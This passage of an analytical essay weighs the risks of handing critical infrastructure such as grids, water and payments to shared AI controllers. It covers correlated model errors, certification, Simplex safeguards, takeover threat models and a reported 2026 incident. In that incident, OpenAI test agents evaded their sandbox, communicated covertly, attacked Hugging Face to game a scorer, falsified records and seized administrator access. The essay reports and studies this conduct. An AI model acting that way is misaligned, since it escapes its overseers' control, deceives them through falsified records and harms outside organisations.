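| Chance that at least one service fails in a year | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance of 20 years without any failure | 37% | 82% |
| Chance that all five fail in the same year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

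The expected number of failures is the same with a shared controller as with separate ones, but the shared controller's failures happen together. Years with any failure are therefore rarer, so the shared controller would probably look successful for decades.

Copies of one model in separate control rooms would fall between the two columns. A fault that appears only at one unusual water level stops one waterworks, but a bad update or a heatwave that strains all five services at once can stop them all. If one fault in ten stops all five, they fail together about once in 1,000 years, still ten million times more often than if they were independent.

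### Restarting everything at once

If a failure of one service costs $1 billion and a joint failure costs $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year under either arrangement. But a joint failure would probably cost far more than $5 billion, because each service needs the others to restart.

When only the electricity fails, phone masts run on batteries and then on diesel generators, and trucks bring more diesel, so grid engineers can phone one another to agree which power station to start next. If fuel deliveries and payments have also stopped, the masts stop working when their diesel runs out. The engineers then can't coordinate the restart, so the fuel depots still have no power to run their pumps.

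If this lengthened the repair from a day to several weeks and raised the cost to $100 billion, the expected loss with a shared controller would be $1 billion a year, 20 times as much as with separate ones. The shared controller would have to fail only once in 2,000 years to match the expected loss of separate ones.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Giving each service a different model may not prevent shared errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even models that look independent may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

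Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models, the kind of AI that produces text, make the same mistakes. They collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models would have picked the same one a third of the time if they had guessed at random. They actually did so 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

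Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Infrastructure operators would all want the most accurate models, so their systems could end up making similar errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar for forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned.

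One of Kim's co-authors later helped to show how fragile such measurements are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of questions, allowing for differences in their difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they also found almost no similarity when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common. If every model in a sample fails on the same question, the method attributes the failures to the question's difficulty rather than to similarity between the models. In the larger set of models, they still found groups that seemed to reflect a common origin.

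It matters little to an operator whether two models fail together because of similar training or because the problem is hard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers, too, the hard parts of the problem caused the joint failures. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that training alone explains the agreement, but much weaker reason to expect different models to fail at different times.

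### Harm without a fault

A shared model can also make decisions worse when it is working normally. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they share its mistakes, and the second firm to choose gets the runner-up from the same list. With its own ranking, it might have found a good candidate whom the algorithm had placed too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

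The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds it in a related model of hiring and concludes that it is not a grave risk to overall welfare. Control rooms also rarely compete in this way, except in an emergency. If five copies of a model then each choose the nearest depot as the best source of diesel, five convoys will arrive there. A single controller planning for all five services could avoid this.

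### What these tests leave out

Answering questions is a poor stand-in for running a power station. The researchers gave every model the same questions, while a waterworks and a grid operator receive different readings. Each model also answered each question only once, whereas in a closed loop a slightly wrong command changes the next reading, so the controller can often correct itself. Because the models were wrong on a sizeable share of the questions, the results are weak evidence of how they would share failures that happen once in 10,000 demands. Many learned controllers, such as the one that cools Google's data centres, aren't language models.

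A simulated market comes closer to a control task, because each order changes the price that traders see next. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) set the true value of an asset, changed it twice, and measured how closely the price followed. The price followed the true value more closely as they replaced more of the random traders with language models.

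They then gave every model the same commentary, which claimed the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the price ended up five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they follow instructions. It still shows that a shared error in the input can do more damage as more participants use AI. The equivalent in infrastructure would be a false weather report that reaches every control room.

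In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, even after accounting for their correct responses to the price. They leave open whether the same happens outside finance.

### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), critical aviation functions such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Nobody can show this by testing alone, because even 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers wrote the program. Under the main software standard, DO-178C, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code.

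A learned model doesn't fit this process, partly because it has no complete specification. An engineer programming a relay can write down the current at which it should open, but one training a grid controller provides examples and a goal, such as keeping the voltage steady at low cost, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers inside the model. No particular group of these numbers corresponds to the requirement "never disconnect a hospital", so a reviewer can't check the model for it line by line.

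*Bounding the Black Box* repeats the claim that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard. The claim holds despite the 737 MAX crashes only because MCAS did what its specification required. Reviewers can miss a deadly mistake in a written specification, and they are likely to find one even harder to spot in a large set of training examples.

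Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. A model that learned to predict a town's water demand from days between 5°C and 30°C may be accurate in that range but badly wrong at 42°C, and tests on ordinary days won't reveal this. Engineers also can't test every combination of readings. With 200 sensors that each read only "high" or "low", there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations. A relay avoids this problem because its rule uses only one reading.

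Updates further weaken the evidence from testing. When a programmer corrects one part of a conventional program, testers can concentrate on that part and whatever depends on it. Retraining can change nearly all the numbers in a model, so a correction to how it handles storms may also change how it handles an ordinary day. Operators could refuse updates, but the provider may stop supporting the old version. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that withdrawing a widely used model can change the risks for many businesses at once.

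Aviation is further along than most industries in dealing with these problems, but it still has no finished standard. A joint European and American group is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. Under its approach, engineers first design and validate the model, then verify the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware (*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, 2025). The standard was still a draft in early October 2026 and was due for publication on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

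Researchers have so far shown that some learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can meet existing requirements up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality (reviewed in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). Flight controls are usually at the top level.

### A simple program that limits the AI

Engineers can't prove that a large learned model is safe, but they can put it inside a system they can check. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the equipment, a much simpler safety controller stands by, and switching logic decides when the simple one takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design as a complement to testing, because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified.

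Take a water tank that overflows at 100%. An AI controls the inlet valve, and the fully open valve raises the level by at most 5 points a minute. The safety controller can only close the valve, which takes two minutes, so the level could rise by up to 10 points in that time. If the reading can also be a minute out of date, the real level may be another 5 points higher. The safety controller therefore has to take over when the reading reaches

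100 − 10 − 5 = 85%.

No command from the AI can then make the tank overflow, whatever is wrong inside the model, as long as the sensor and the valve work. The drawback is that the operator can't use the top 15% of the tank.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to safety controllers that engineers can't verify in advance either. The method checks the controllers' commands as the system runs. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, it prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

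*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that the switching logic is the hardest part to design. For the tank, this logic is one number. For a national grid, it would have to recognise combinations of voltages, flows and switched-off equipment from which no safety controller could recover. The tank also has a safe action, which is to stop filling, but a grid has no equivalent, so its safety controller would have to keep the whole country supplied. That controller would amount to a second grid control system, which the owner would have to maintain for years without using.

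A limit on commands also does not protect against a command the AI fails to give. If the AI schedules too few power stations for tomorrow evening, it breaks no limit. By the time the frequency falls, the safety controller may have no spare power station to start.

In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to retrain the AI and return control to it. If the same model runs many services, a single fault could switch all of them to their safety controllers at once. That would be much better than losing them all, but each service would have less capacity just when the others needed more from it.

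### Several models in parallel

Another proposal is to have different models work on the same task and follow the majority. This helps less than one would expect from the number of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

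A formula shows why adding more models soon stops helping. If N models make errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one small model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand would be worth hardly more. Ten models drawn from different families would be worth about 2.2. Begin and colleagues also found that training models to give answers that people prefer raised the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one comparison. Their questions were designed to catch common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect.

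AI could also write conventional control programs, which engineers can inspect before using them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

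A majority vote among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures about threefold, from 387 to 131 per million, whereas voting among the students' programs had cut failures about 17-fold. The comparison is rough because more than half of the AI programs never failed and a few bad ones account for most of the average.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permitted. Emergencies often produce extreme inputs, so voting may help least when operators need it most.

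Voting is harder still for plans. If one model's plan is to start power station A, another's is to start station B and a third's is to import power, no plan has a majority, even if any of the three would work. Mixing two of the plans could be worse than following any one of them. Disagreement is probably more useful as a warning that sends the decision to a person, if there is time.

Using a different model for each of the five services, without voting, seems a simpler way to prevent them from failing together. The operators would have to check which underlying model each product uses, since two suppliers may sell products based on the same one. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers about this.

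### The case for sharing

Today's services can also fail together, because they use the same grid, phone networks and often the same cloud provider. The CrowdStrike file stopped computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning. If 1% of each service's failures come from a cause that stops all five, they already fail together about once in 10,000 years, a million times the rate calculated for separate controllers.

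If a shared controller failed only once in 10,000 years, the joint disaster would be about that likely, and most of the smaller failures would be eliminated. A shared controller might also be easier to improve, because a single fix benefits everyone who installs the corrected version, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes.

This is a serious argument, but nobody could confirm that the controller was that reliable. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. A thousand control rooms could accumulate that much operation in 30 years, if nobody updated the model in the meantime. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than 30,000 years of independent operation, because a heatwave that affects all thousand rooms is closer to one test than to a thousand.

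The stronger argument for a shared controller is that it could combine information from different sectors. After a blackout, it might have data showing that a phone exchange has two hours of battery left and that engineers need that exchange to restart a power station. It could then send the first available electricity to the exchange. At present, different companies hold these two pieces of information, and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, failed voice links between such companies slowed the restoration of power.

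But most of that advantage comes from sharing information rather than from giving one system authority over the equipment. A planning program with data from all five services could point out the failing exchange to their operators just as well, and if it broke down, the services would keep running. If a controller in charge of all five failed, it couldn't coordinate their recovery the way it could after a storm.

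## A controller that acts on its own, and whether it could be switched off

A shared model can do great harm just by making mistakes. A more capable system might also make its own plans, take steps that nobody asked for, and hold authority over electricity, fuel and payments at once. Researchers use the term "agent" for software that chooses its own steps towards a goal. If an agent ran essential services, its operators would have to consider whether it might work against them, and whether they could manage without it.

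### Christiano's point of no recovery

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this could go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doesn't expect one malicious machine to take over suddenly. In his account, people hand over control gradually because the systems are useful:

1. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well.
2. Some of these systems may pursue influence, such as control over money or equipment, rather than the task itself. They score just as well, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence.
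3. Companies and governments put the systems to work widely.
4. From time to time a system fails badly. People fix the small failures, but may then never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.
5. Dependence grows until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.
6. A system that seeks influence now has less reason to behave well, because people can't afford to remove it.
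7. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack upsets a few systems. Their failures put others into unfamiliar conditions, and the trouble spreads.

Any heavily automated society could suffer such a cascade. Christiano thinks it would differ from a normal accident because the systems seeking influence would still be there afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. People could also lose control without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might one day give an order that their automated forces don't carry out.

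The most uncertain part of the argument is whether training would produce systems that seek influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would, but finds it very plausible. Influence helps with almost any goal, and few possible goals match what the developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do the task straightforwardly before it is capable enough to gain from pretending to.

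One reader commented that AI-run companies could merge more easily than human-run ones, so a country competing with others might let a single AI run its whole economy. Christiano replied that this would worsen the risks he describes.

### How an agent differs from a fault

A software fault doesn't react to attempts to repair it. The British flight-plan program of 2023 would have failed on the same flight plan whether or not its backup worked, and correcting its search code would have permanently fixed the fault. An agent that seeks influence might behave differently depending on whether people can replace it.

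Suppose, with invented numbers, that going along with its operators is worth 10 to such an agent. Breaking away is worth 100 if people can't recover and nothing if they can. If people would recover with probability r, breaking away is worth on average

100 × (1 − r).

At r = 99% that is 1, so the agent does better by cooperating. At r = 80% it is 20, so the agent does better by breaking away. The better choice switches at r = 90%.

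A manual fallback would therefore limit the damage from any failure and give an agent of this kind less reason to cause one. The example also shows that ten thousand good days while people could easily take over are weak evidence of how the agent would behave once they no longer could. The calculations for reactor software assumed that the tests were a random sample of the conditions the software would face, but nobody can safely include a real loss of control in that sample.

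### When nobody needs the staff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has seen a society without it. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

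Competition could lead there without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human checks may lose business to one that doesn't. As AI companies grow richer, they can also influence laws that might have slowed them down. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If young engineers expect AI to run the grid in ten years, few will learn to run it by hand, and the manual fallback could disappear before the AI is ready.

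Christiano argues in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the people who install AI today often have to understand the job well, but AI could take over the work of installing it too.

The argument assumes that people who aren't needed lose their influence. Retired people seem to be a counterexample, because many democracies treat them generously although they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those democracies still depend on everyone else's work and taxes. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in several such accounts. If progress stalled while AI still needed people to handle unusual cases, the staff would keep much of their bargaining power.

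### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but which people still control. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. In safety-critical fields, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, partly because of regulation. That would leave time to build controls into each product, and they expect existing institutions to be able to keep people in charge.

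Nuclear plants fit this account well, since US owners have taken decades to adopt digital protection systems. Air traffic control is a weaker fit because the FAA extended SMART nationwide within weeks, though only in an advisory role.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, over drastic restrictions on AI. In her reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035, but argues that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

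Slow adoption is a good argument against expecting a sudden takeover of the grid, but a weaker one against Christiano and Kulveit, because dependence can also build up slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which small disruptions gradually weaken society until one event causes a catastrophe. Over thirty years of careful adoption, institutions could build a fallback, but everyone able to operate it could also retire in that time. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether institutions will keep paying for a fallback they rarely use.

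### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

OpenAI let three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

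The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many of their tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

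A grid controller can face an impossible task. If demand exceeds supply and no reserves are left, some customers have to lose power. Suppose training has rewarded an AI controller for never disconnecting anyone. It should still cut off some customers, but a persistent agent might look for another way to get a good score, such as altering the record of who lost power.

### What the agents did after a repair

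By early July the agents' heavy use had knocked out an internal service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Within days, agents in the restarted tests had found a new way to communicate.

This is the closest the incident came to a fault that reacts to attempts to repair it, though the reaction probably wasn't deliberate. New agents faced the same impossible tasks and looked for ways around the same restrictions. OpenAI had blocked some of the workarounds but hadn't fixed the cause, so a lasting repair would have to change how it trains and tests its models.

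The incident provides little evidence that agents resist being switched off. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents took part in risky experiments to help the group, and that some of these ended their own runs. An agent that put its own survival first would be unlikely to do that. However, the group kept working when individual agents stopped, so the behaviour isn't entirely reassuring. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests. Its summary doesn't mention any agent trying to prevent this.

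The investigation also didn't cover anything after the events of 13 July, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

The agents also falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These were small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. Investigators of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts had to deal with missing or unclear records, but not with records that the equipment had altered to make itself look better.

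### Controls that existed but weren't in use

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that the rate of agent attacks on infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both findings support Narayanan and Kapoor, and fit the large gap between models and products that Narayanan describes in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides.

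These are OpenAI's own figures, calculated after the event. Even a 100-fold reduction may be too little when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did. The monitoring didn't help in July because nobody had applied it to these tests. Knight Capital's trading limit was similarly useless in 2012 because it was unconnected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several earlier warnings. One of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the staff who handled the July outage didn't know how important this was.

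An AI that monitors another AI may share its faults. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model, and Wijk and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Dung and Mai argue more generally that using several layers of AI safety measures helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

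Opinions differ on how alarming the incident was. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is much more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with similar cheating six months earlier, the incident "feels like" more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could influence later models, which governments and armies might come to depend on.

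Her estimate is a personal judgement about a trend, and each later step in her scenario is uncertain. The employee's description is compatible with that scenario, because agents can do harm without intending it. The incident is strong evidence that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they would take over a grid.

### Other targets and the November outages

A few days before the agents targeted Hugging Face, one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, to look for a solution to its task, OpenAI reports. Later, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

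Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model, but some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. These copies also misbehaved, putting some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had switched off some of that model's safeguards for the tests.

The agents in these cybersecurity tests had orders to attack something, and they went further than they should have. A controller whose job is to keep voltages steady might exceed its instructions less often. None of the agents ran a power grid or other essential service, so no one had to remove them from one.

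In November 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he believed AI had caused that month's outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft. His source was a technology industry contact he wouldn't name, and in the same interview he called the incidents unrelated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). The FAA, Microsoft and Chase gave other causes.

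Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that sources in banking and at the National Security Agency gave Congress a more specific explanation. They said AI models had found many security flaws, and organisations overloaded their systems by installing too many fixes at once. That could explain the trouble at Chase, which an FBI official traced to new software released that day. It doesn't explain the ground stop, which began when a network device was installed. Even if the explanation is right, people chose to install the fixes, and no AI agent was in control.

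### Eighteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two products share one underlying model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both products for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after suspending it.

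Suppose an American grid operator had been using Fable 5 to control power stations. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. On a hot day, many US grids carry the most power close to that hour. Relays and governors would have kept working, but someone would soon have had to adjust the stations' output targets, and the operator would have needed a plan for Saturday by the end of the evening.

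The operator could have switched to another Anthropic model, since the others stayed available, but it might never have tested that model on its grid. Conventional software would have been a safer fallback if the operator still maintained it. A copy of the AI on the operator's own computers would have kept running without Anthropic. But the order might have made it illegal for some staff to use that copy, and Anthropic couldn't have stopped the copy if it had misbehaved.

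The operator could also have asked for an exemption, and the government would probably have granted one to avoid a blackout. Mythos 5 returned early for some approved US organisations. But an exemption would have left the model running where its mistakes could do the most harm. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 quickly because it was three days old and few people depended on it. The same order might have been impossible to carry out if the model had been in control rooms for ten years.

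The restored service also behaved slightly differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked dangerous requests but also blocked harmless ones more often, and it sent blocked requests to an older model. In a control room, the older model might then have given some of the commands, even if the operator had never tested it for the job.

### False alarms and pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The pause did not apply to models that customers were already using. In late August, the company was still delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

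OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools, which means acting on other software rather than only answering questions, and would include opening a valve. If a supplier suspended tool use for its customers, an AI controller would stop, but a model that only writes recommendations could keep running. A grid operator couldn't plan its staffing around a suspension that lasted until the supplier had more evidence of good behaviour.

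Under another of OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. That seems sensible for a test, where a false alarm wastes a little time. If a false alarm shut down a grid controller, it would be like a relay disconnecting a healthy power line. If hundreds of control rooms used the same model, one false alarm at the supplier could stop them all.

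### The price of a tested fallback

Christiano warned that reducing dependence on fragile automation might be very expensive. A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that the cost depends heavily on when the operator starts.

Suppose a grid needs ten control desks staffed around the clock, with six people for each desk to cover shifts, leave and training. At $200,000 a person, the 60 staff cost $12 million a year. One day a month, they run the grid without the AI. If the AI normally saves $2 million a day in fuel, these 12 days cost another $24 million, for a total of $36 million a year.

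Now suppose that without this practice, an 18-day suspension would force the operator to cut off a tenth of a 25 GW demand. Customers would go without

2,500 MW × 432 hours = 1.08 million MWh.

If each undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000, the loss is $10.8 billion. The fallback would then be worth paying for if such a suspension happened more often than once every 300 years.

The operator would have to test running the grid with the AI disconnected, because standby equipment can fail when it is needed. Both of Portugal's black-start stations failed at first in 2025. These tests could cause a blackout, so the operator would have to start on mild days with low demand and keep conventional software ready.

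The calculation leaves out the loss of any capacity that AI adds, which may become the largest cost. If AI lets the same power lines carry 20% more than people can manage, a manual fallback works only if the operator can quickly give up that 20%. The operator could sell the extra capacity only to customers who agree to lose it, such as data centres that can postpone some of their work. This is much easier to arrange before homes and hospitals depend on the extra power. A regulator could therefore require the fallback from the start and let the AI's authority grow only as long as the practice days succeed.

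### Who gives the orders

Even if the controller works perfectly and people can switch it off, whoever commands it controls everything it runs. Today a government that wants to cut off electricity, phones and payments in a rebellious city needs help from several companies and many employees, any of whom might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. With a single AI controller, one order could be enough, and the threat of that order might silence people even if no service is ever cut. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even autocratic governments have needed some popular support or acquiescence to function.

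The controller's owner might not be the only one able to give such orders. The supplier can change the model, and the supplier's government can give the supplier orders. In June 2026 a US order made Fable 5 unavailable to users around the world. Its stated subject was national security, but a US government that wanted to put pressure on another country could use the same power if that country's grid relied on an American model.

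Governments already have emergency powers over infrastructure, and in a democracy courts and voters can hold them to account. A controller could also keep records that no single official can delete, and designers could train it to refuse unlawful orders. But it might then refuse legitimate orders too, as in Christiano's example of automated forces, so designers would have to choose how much risk of misuse and how much risk of disobedience to accept.

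Part of this choice would go away if no single controller were in charge. Separate organisations could keep separate controllers for electricity, phones and payments, and an order to cut off a whole city could require approval from two of those organisations. Relays and automatic load-shedding would still act without approval, since they respond to measurements rather than orders. Hospitals could keep generators that staff can start by hand. The separate controllers might coordinate less well in an emergency, but the organisations could still share data about fuel, batteries and repairs.
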